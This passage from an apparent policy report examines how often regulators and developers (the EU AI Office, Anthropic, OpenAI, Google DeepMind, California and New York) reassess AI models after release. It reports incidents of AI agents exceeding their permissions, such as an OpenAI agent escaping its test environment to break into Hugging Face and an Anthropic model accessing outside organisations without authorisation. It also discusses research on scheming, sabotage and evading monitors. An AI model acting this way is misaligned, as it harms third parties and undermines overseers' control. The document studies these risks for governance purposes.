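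The August finding falls under the loosest deadline, a "reasonable time" that starts when the developer learns of the method on 9 August, not when the evaluators publish. They could publish on 20 September, when the 30 business days end, and the prospect of publicity might hurry the developer more than the code does. If the new assessment showed that the risk was unacceptable, the developer would have to act under Measure 4.2 before continuing, perhaps by limiting the tools to customers it had vetted. If a criminal had already used the method in a serious break-in, the developer would also have to submit an initial incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

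Without the new tools or the outside finding, the developer could have skipped the updates due on 2 September 2027 and 2 March 2028 because nothing would have changed. The AI Office would then have received no update between 2 March 2027 and 10 April 2028, a little over 13 months.

On 20 March 2028 in the table, the developer uses the exception for an imminent successor, which depends on a forecast. If the successor were delayed from April to July, the developer would have skipped an update that turned out to be required. The code has no rule for this, though the obvious remedy is to send the update as soon as the delay becomes clear.

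### Updates that escape assessment

Updates to AI models escape assessment, according to a piece on OECD.AI, the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The age check that stopped returning answers is a small example of this danger.

The code partly answers this argument by requiring a developer that makes a large enough change to complete a full assessment before offering the new version. Samwald and colleagues also count fine-tuned models, and models with different tools or safeguards, as versions of the same model, so a developer can't avoid the duty by calling an update a variant.

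A developer can still make smaller changes without updating the report, because it decides whether a change is material. It might adjust a model every few weeks and reasonably conclude each time that the safety justification still holds, but the changes could add up to a model quite unlike the one in the report. The IAEA recommends periodic reviews of nuclear plants partly because small changes can accumulate in this way.

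The six-month update should catch changes that accumulate in a top model, because the exception for unchanged models compares the model with the last report, not with last week's version. A superseded model has no scheduled update, so a developer that keeps adjusting one for its remaining customers would have to notice the accumulated changes itself, perhaps through its light tests. A simple amendment could fix this by requiring a scheduled update for any model that is still on sale and has changed at all since its last report.

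The code also offers little help to companies that build products on these models. They do not receive the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, and the published summary may omit the details they need to decide whether to repeat their own tests.

### The case against heavier duties

While the experts were drafting the code, industry representatives objected to six-monthly assessments of whether a company's safety procedures were adequate and being followed. They argued that a fixed interval would not reflect risk and would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. They wanted companies to report when something relevant changed instead. The final text requires these assessments every 12 months.

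The objection has some merit. The people who understand dangerous capabilities well enough to do a full assessment are often the same people who test the next model. If nothing relevant has happened, the AI Office may learn little from a second report six months after the first. Leading developers also tend to release new top models within months of each other, and each new model needs a full assessment anyway.

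If only relevant changes trigger a review, the system depends on the company to notice them and admit that they matter. Developers that monitor their models least thoroughly would find the fewest reasons to report. A fixed date requires every developer to check for changes, and the code already reduces the effort by letting developers reuse earlier work. Smaller companies may also write less detailed reports.

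Meta declined to sign the code of practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Signatories can withdraw, so heavier duties could lead some to leave. A company that left would still have to comply with Article 55, but the AI Office would have to assess its methods individually, which takes more work than checking them against the code.

The AI Office's capacity is another limit. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If ten developers each had two models on the six-month schedule, and none used an exception, the office would receive 40 scheduled updates a year, one per safety employee, in addition to reports on new models and triggered updates. It could probably read them all but could not repeat many of the tests. Europe's experience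 with pesticides suggests hiring more reviewers before shortening the interval between updates.

### Models released before August 2025

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in spring 2025, but not to GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

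Every general-purpose model with systemic risk that is still on the market in August 2027 will have to comply with the EU AI Act, however old it is. The Act is less strict with older high-risk systems, many of which can stay exempt as long as their design does not change significantly.

By then, developers will have retired many of the older models, so those models will never need an assessment under these rules. The rest will probably need one full assessment and then only triggered updates, because newer models will have overtaken them. A model on sale for more than two years would then get its first review under the Act around the time the code stops requiring regular ones.

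If an update counts as a version of an existing model, a developer could argue that a product it improved in 2026 still has until August 2027 to comply because the original went on sale before the cut-off. A large change would make that argument less convincing, but the code's definitions do not set a threshold for when a version becomes a new model.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, as explained in the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models,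 block market access* (2026).

| Power | How it could lead to a review of a released model |
| --- | --- |
| Request information | The AI Office asks for the latest report, test results or monitoring data |
| Evaluate the model | The AI Office, or experts it appoints, test the model themselves |
| Require measures | The Commission tells the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
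| Fine the developer | The Commission penalises a breach of the Act or a failure to cooperate |

These powers partly make up for the developers' discretion under the code. If a company decides that a new attack does not undermine its safety justification, the AI Office can ask for its reasons and then run its own tests. The Act also created a panel of independent scientific experts who can prompt the AI Office to do so by issuing a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. That deadline is more definite than the developer's "reasonable" time, but it does not cover the review itself.

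### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler recalls that the regulator took a very cooperative approach before August.

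Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions about evaluator access and monitoring correspond closely to Measure 3.5. The Commission did not send the safety questions to some developers of advanced models because it had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

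Attention soon turned to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

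The Commission was investigating both companies by October, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing. If they are right, a model could cause real damage in a developer's test, and the Commission would have no case under the Act until the developer put the model on the market.

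In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission had not announced the withdrawal or recall of any model.

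The dispute concerns testing, so it may reveal little about whether the AI Office will enforce the six-month updates. Whatever the lawyers conclude, the break-ins may have obliged several signatories to update their reports on models already on sale, because a serious incident or near miss with a similar model is one of Measure 7.6's five examples of grounds for an update. The reports go to the AI Office, so the public cannot check whether the signatories updated them.

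## Review schedules of AI developers and American state laws

After releasing a model, an AI developer can review that model, the company's safety framework, or both. The framework is the company's policy for handling severe risks from all its models.

California and New York require developers to review their frameworks every year but not to retest released models. Anthropic promises a report covering all its released models every three to six months, a more definite commitment on released models than OpenAI or Google DeepMind makes.

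### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on its coverage date, which is at most 30 days before publication, as well as any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe the models' capabilities and behaviour, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

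This is a periodic review, but the policy does not clearly require new tests. Anthropic must report test results for each model, but the policy does not prohibit reusing results from the model's release. Anthropic may also analyse similar models together.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its contents list shows that only about one page (pp. 75–76) covers models other than the two most capable, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. That may be enough for misalignment, since an argument that the strongest model could not secretly sabotage its developer should usually hold for weaker ones too. Applying the strongest model's assessment to weaker models would be riskier for misuse, because an older model may have weaker safeguards than its successor.

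Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis of a single model when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it discovers that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for example, covered Claude Mythos Preview in April, between the first two Risk Reports.

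Both triggers concern new models. If outsiders found a much better way to elicit an old model's hacking skills, Anthropic's policy would not require a reassessment before the next Risk Report, though the EU code of practice probably would.

A new model can also narrowly miss a report. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July, so it did not have to include a model released on 16 July. The next report is not due until 14 February 2027, so such a model could be on sale for almost seven months before a Risk Report covered it, unless it was significantly more capable than its predecessors. Claude Opus 5 is one of the models released after the coverage date.

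### From three months to six

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or keeping the best of several attempts.

Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. A fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, would also require new tests. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

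That argument is reasonable, since a delay of three days hardly matters and a rushed test that underestimates a model could do more harm than a good test that arrives late. But Anthropic chose the longer interval because of its staff's workload, and gave no evidence that a model's risks change slowly enough for a six-month interval to be safe. Anthropic could also extend its own deadline by changing its policy, whereas the EU had to pass a law to extend its deadline for medical devices.

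In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now has a fixed interval for Risk Reports but no longer has one for tests.

### The August report's correction

In August 2026, Anthropic changed a verdict it had published in February. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

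Anthropic overlooked these platforms in its February report. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to low.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 conversations and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise dangerous biology.

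Retesting the models would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how Anthropic ran them and they could have performed exactly as they did before release. A nuclear review would cover this kind of fault when assessing the actual condition of the plant. The gap had closed by April, so the August report did not protect anyone from it, but it gave Anthropic a scheduled occasion to correct its earlier conclusion in public.

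Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, for a different reason. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of models misbehaving during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Periodic reviews should allow for such changes, since an incident can weaken confidence in a safety argument without disproving any step of it.

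The two reports are hard to compare because Anthropic changed its standards between them. In February, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording fits the danger better, which may be true. But its board can change the company's standards between reports, whereas a nuclear operator has to agree on its standards with the regulator before a review starts.

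### Who checks Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public-benefit mission.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review at any time. It had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

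METR has reviewed parts of both reports anyway. It concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and broad questions. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May 2026, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. An outside reviewer can therefore get a risk report changed even if no law requires the developer to act on the review.

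The reviews of the August report varied in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

METR had much better access for a second review, which covered automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered, and an early warning is not of much use if it takes that long to confirm.

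METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

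Anthropic also had an instance of its own model Mythos 5 check the August report's section on misalignment. The instance had access to internal messages, documents and code, and the check took 24 minutes. Its review described one part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A model can read far more internal material in 24 minutes than METR's staff could, but Mythos 5 is a strange choice of reviewer because the report is about whether that model can be trusted.

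All of these reviews concern Anthropic's assessment of its models. Under its policy, Anthropic also commissions outsiders about once a year to check whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This check does not cover substance, so Anthropic could pass by publishing every report on time, even if all the risk ratings in them were wrong.

### OpenAI's reviews before each wider release

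In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face and a model called Astra had come close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). These events triggered the review, whereas a yearly review might have come months too early or too late to learn from the break-in.

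OpenAI reviews individual models at set stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. This timing is sensible because each step gives more people access. But both reviews take place before release, so they do not cover a model that has been on sale for a year.

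The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment of a released model if OpenAI changes how it offers the model so much that the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. The framework's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing its weights. An internal group of safety advisers reviews the results and advises the company's leadership. Because the trigger depends on something OpenAI does, it would not clearly cover a new attack by outsiders or a better way of eliciting the model's abilities. However, OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it also has to follow the code's six-month schedule for its most capable models.

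OpenAI's goals for safety cases still mostly concern training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI systems behave in more complex ways with each new level of capability. If OpenAI cannot yet write a rigorous safety case for a model in training, it will have at least as much trouble working out how long one stays valid after release.

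### Google DeepMind's regular tests

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Like Anthropic's early schedule, this one was based on progress in development rather than time since release.

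Under the 2025 versions of the framework, Google DeepMind writes a safety case for models that reach a critical level. An internal governance body has to approve it before general release, and the company then updates it as testers find new weaknesses and as its understanding of the threats changes. This is the closest the company comes to promising a review of a particular released model. The updates have no fixed interval, and the process does not apply to models that stay below every critical level.

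### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

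New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment dropped that ban and replaced most of the text with rules close to California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
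| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Review of the safety framework | At least once a year, by the developer | At least once a year, by the developer |
| New model, or substantial modification of an old one | The developer publishes a report, including a summary of its risk assessments | The same |
| Unchanged model already on sale | No repeat test | No repeat test |
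| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under both laws, an unchanged model can stay on sale indefinitely after a single assessment. Developers must report serious incidents, but neither law requires them to reassess the model afterwards. Developers also decide what counts as a substantial modification, although California requires them to explain in their frameworks how they decide.

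The only interval shorter than a year in SB 53 applies to developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from this use. Frequent reporting makes sense for models that write much of a company's code and could interfere with its safety work. It is still odd that a model used by a few thousand employees may appear in four reports a year while one used by millions of customers needs none after its release.

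California's SB 53 might make a voluntary promise enforceable, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If a company promised in its framework to retest every released model twice a year, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if it failed to do so. This gives companies a reason to leave such promises out. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific definitions in a separate compliance framework. A late Risk Report would therefore not necessarily break the law, though a false one might, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

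Legislators could close much of the gap by requiring each framework to state how often the developer will reassess models still on sale, and why. The developer would choose the interval, which would fit the approach of both laws: they let developers choose their methods and then hold them to what they have published.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The date a framework sets for the next report does not show how long the evidence in the last one remains reliable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raised this question in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

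The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It had two main premises. The first was that a model could cause such harm only if it could both hide its actions as skillfully as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation, such as how its developer monitors it. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging by its results on tests, was not capable enough in at least one of these areas.

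Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. They first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns. Then they checked its logic, mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three opposing arguments.

The reviewers found problems with both steps. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. A single bad change that ordinary checks miss can evidently cause severe harm, so a harmful model might not need to be unusually good at hiding. The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim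 that it lacked them in real use.

They also could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. If the safety case does not define the system, nobody can tell whether it still applies after a new tool is added.

Barrett and colleagues recommended that reviewers ask the developer how long a safety case is valid and what justifies that period. They judged the document by the standard for a release decision, though they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. Some of its gaps are easier to excuse if it was only a research exercise.

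### Why the reviewers doubted the alert threshold

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. Its schedule of regular tests depends on the assumption that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the models the company develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. This assumption appears in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model and its tests.

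Suppose the critical level is completing 80% of a set of tasks, and the alert threshold is 50%. A new model completes 45%, so it passes. The company then assumes that no model it builds before the next test will reach 80%. This assumption is safe if the gap is wide and progress is slow, but a sudden jump could take a model past both the alert threshold and the critical level between two tests.

Barrett and colleagues saw a particular reason to worry about such a jump. Google DeepMind is working to strengthen abilities whose absence its safety case relies on, because an AI product is more useful when it understands its own situation and has some of the skills that a model would need to hide its actions. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, similar to the EU code's provision that developers list the conditions under which their justification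 would fail.

This objection shows that the assumption needs a justification, but does not disprove it. The reviewers did not report any model crossing a critical level between tests, and a company can want an ability without gaining it quickly. But the gap between the two thresholds must also be wide enough to allow for measurement errors, which can be large, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5 showed.

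For a model already on sale, the gap also has to allow for better elicitation. The model in the example might rise from 45% to 60% within a year of its release. A company that tests only its new models would not notice the increase.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes another way to extend an old assessment. In that pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope can save a lot of repeated work if the new models are similar enough, but it does not by itself set a date after which someone must check the argument again.

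The review also gives a rough idea of how much work regular outside checks would take. At four person-months each, four reviews a year would take 16 person-months, or one and a third full-time staff for each safety case. A large developer could easily afford that, but timing is a bigger problem. The review took three months, which would leave no time between quarterly reviews, and it covered only one round of criticism, with no developer reply or second look. It appeared ten months after the model card, by which time Google had released Gemini 3 Pro.

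### Updating a safety case from live indicators

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking each safety case to measurements that the developer keeps collecting after release, so that reassessing it need not wait for the next scheduled review. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the safety standard UL 4600 recommends "safety performance indicators". Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and crossing the limit casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case.

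Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur break into a company's network. To support this claim, it might test the model on a set of hacking tasks, using the best publicly known software, and set a limit of 20% on the success rate. It reruns the tasks every month. When somebody publishes better software and the rate reaches 25%, the system marks the claim as doubtful, identifies the larger conclusions that depend on it, and alerts the people responsible for the model. They decide whether to repair the argument, add safeguards or restrict the model.

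Cârlan and colleagues called their method semi-automated because software can find the affected parts of an argument, but people still have to judge whether the argument holds. They demonstrated it on a template for a safety case about hacking.

The method would make triggered reviews more reliable, because the developer would have to choose the triggers and their limits in advance. It would also take less work than rewriting the whole case every few months. But it can only detect changes that somebody thought to measure. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, the filters and the logs were both off, so an indicator that counted blocked requests for help with weapons would have shown nothing alarming. A scheduled review gives people a reason to look for dangers that have no indicator, though Anthropic's first Risk Report missed this problem too.

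In the same year, Buhl and colleagues wrote that the timing of safety case updates needed more research. Companies and regulators have since set some intervals for new reports, which are due every three to six months at Anthropic and every six months, with exceptions, under the EU code. They have made less progress on deciding how long the underlying evidence stays valid. Anthropic defended its move to six months by citing workload and quality, and in 2026 Barrett and colleagues still had to recommend that reviewers ask developers to justify a safety case's duration. Formal rules for when evidence expires have so far only been proposed.

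## Proposals to approve AI models for a limited time

Researchers and campaign groups have proposed requiring developers to get a licence or certificate before offering an advanced AI model. These plans describe the first approval in much more detail than what happens afterwards. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), one of the most thorough, rejects regular renewal. Saparning's *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would put an expiry date on every certificate but does not specify how long it should last.

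### Certification modelled on aircraft

Salvador's plan mainly follows the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs, with some ideas from drug regulation. A new federal regulator would cover any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. The developer would go through four stages:

1. Before training, the developer predicts how the model's abilities will grow and describes its safety and security measures. It can't start until the regulator authorises the training.
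2. During training, the developer tests the model at intervals. If the results differ too much from its predictions, it has to revise them, and the regulator can pause the training. Meanwhile, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator gets full access to the model, checks the results and repeats a sample of the tests.
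4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal.

The regulator also issues instructions for keeping the model safe while it is in service. The developer and the regulator must test the model periodically, using the best elicitation methods available at the time. The developer reports incidents, and inspectors visit more often if the model is riskier. If the developer wants to fine-tune the model to fix a newly discovered problem, it notifies the regulator and may have to repeat some tests, but it can usually keep offering the model in the meantime. The regulator can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

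### Why Salvador would not require renewal

Salvador writes that certifications "need not require regular renewal", because the frontier of AI moves quickly. Presumably, a better model will have replaced the certified one before its renewal is due. That is often true of a company's top model, but customers may keep using older models for years.

Rapid progress is also a reason to retest a model sooner. Salvador justifies the periodic tests partly because new technology can make an existing model more effective. Salvador and a supporter of expiry dates would therefore agree that released models need retesting, but disagree about what should happen if nobody does it. Under Salvador's plan, the model stays in use until the regulator acts. The plan also gives no interval for the tests, which makes it hard to tell when one is late.

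Drug regulation offers some evidence on how often companies complete work they commit to doing after approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, with 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted results for another eight. Some of the other 51 may have had later deadlines, but drug approvals do not normally expire, so the companies could keep selling the drugs while the studies were unfinished.

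Drug companies depend on a stream of new approvals, but most of the studies they promised were not complete after five years. This casts doubt on Salvador's argument about AI developers. Salvador expects them to behave well after approval because they will soon need approval for their next model, and a company in trouble with the regulator could quickly fall behind its competitors. A renewal would give the regulator a second chance to ask for missing work, while the company needs its approval.

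### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants the US Congress to turn the body founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold as in the EU's rules on systemic risk.
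- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres above a certain size, which would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence, for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would have to declare the product's purpose and the sector that will use it.

None of the three licences in ControlAI's plan has an expiry date or a renewal procedure. A security board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application, so a licence would in practice last until the board intervened. The regulator would monitor models repeatedly, but ControlAI does not set a schedule.

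The application licence also covers modifications to approved models, particularly those that make a model more capable. A new application would get automatic approval if it closely resembled an existing licence and involved no significant increase in capability. This would save a lot of work on near-identical products, but it would be a bad rule for renewals. An unchanged model would always meet both conditions, so it could be renewed without reassessment, as can happen under the EU code's exception for unchanged models.

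### Certificates that computers can check

Saparning's plan differs from ControlAI's in approving each deployment of an AI system, such as one hospital's use of a program to decide which patients to treat first. It scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures: risk (R), alignment with human goals and professional rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and the quality of records for auditors (T). The basic rule is:

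approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold that a country sets for a given field. The rule makes sense only if a higher risk score means a safer system, but Saparning defines the score as the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose the threshold for hospital software is 80, and a system scores 90, 88, 84, 92 and 76. Its average is 86, but it fails because its score for records, 76, is below the threshold. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also meet the threshold. If the score of 84 had an interval from 79 to 89, the system would fail on that measure too.

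An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. The authority can revoke or suspend the certificate earlier if there is a serious incident, the evidence turns out to be wrong, the system changes beyond its approved scope or regulators change the thresholds. The authority can also approve a system on condition that it is reassessed more often than usual. But Saparning does not explain what a renewal would involve, who would carry it out or what would happen if it ran late.

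The most useful feature of Saparning's plan is that anyone who needs to can check by computer whether a certificate is still valid. In New York, outsiders cannot tell an employer whose bias audit has lapsed from one that never used a hiring tool. Under the plan, a hospital's purchasing software could automatically reject a product whose certificate has expired, and an insurer could require a valid certificate for cover. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement.

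Saparning borrows some of this technology from the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Those certificates also expire, but a computer can renew one in seconds because it only has to confirm who controls the site. Renewing an AI certificate would require new safety tests. Since each deployment has its own certificate, a program used at 500 hospitals could need 500 renewals, unless the hospitals could share most of the evidence.

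Saparning also claims that a system which drifts out of compliance would automatically lose its permission, but this would happen only if somebody measured the drift. Otherwise the system would keep its permission until the expiry date, so the length of the certificate matters a great deal.

### Yearly reassessment in criminal justice

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* is part of a framework for assessing AI systems, from an American think tank. It recommends reassessing "substantial-risk" systems every year. It also calls for an immediate full assessment after any of five events:

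- an update changes the system's main functions or the way it learns or makes decisions
- somebody uses the system for a new purpose or on a new population
- the system behaves unexpectedly, makes systematic errors or gets worse
- somebody finds bias or a possible breach of constitutional rights
- the relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change

Suppose a police force uses software to match faces from security cameras with photographs of people it has arrested. Using the same software on driving licence photographs would trigger a full assessment, even if the vendor had changed nothing. A court ruling on police searches could also trigger one. However, the list of triggers does not clearly cover the publication of a better test, so the software might not face that test until its yearly reassessment.

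The Council's recommendations include both periodic and triggered reviews but no expiry date. A system can stay in use if its yearly reassessment is late. It has to stop operating only if a reassessment moves it into the "prohibited" category.

The Council advises agencies to negotiate contracts with vendors that assign responsibility for monitoring and reassessment. An agency could set its own expiry date through a contract under which its right to use the system ends after 12 months unless it has accepted a new assessment. This wouldn't require a licensing law, but the vendor would have to agree.

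| Proposal | What needs approval or assessment | Expiry date | Reassessment | What can end permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvador | Models above a computation threshold | None | Periodic tests, with no stated interval | Suspension or revocation by the regulator |
| ControlAI | Training, large data centres and applications | None | Repeated monitoring, with no stated interval | A shutdown order from the security board |
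| Saparning | Each deployment | Yes, but of no stated length | Faster reassessment as a possible condition | Expiry, suspension or revocation |
| Council on Criminal Justice | AI systems in criminal justice | None | Every year for substantial-risk systems, and after five kinds of event | Reclassification as prohibited |

### American clearances in 2026

The United States has no general licensing law for AI models, but in the summer of 2026 its government influenced when the public could use them. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. OpenAI said that week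 it would comply, Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

What followed looked less voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance |
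| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removes them from public access |
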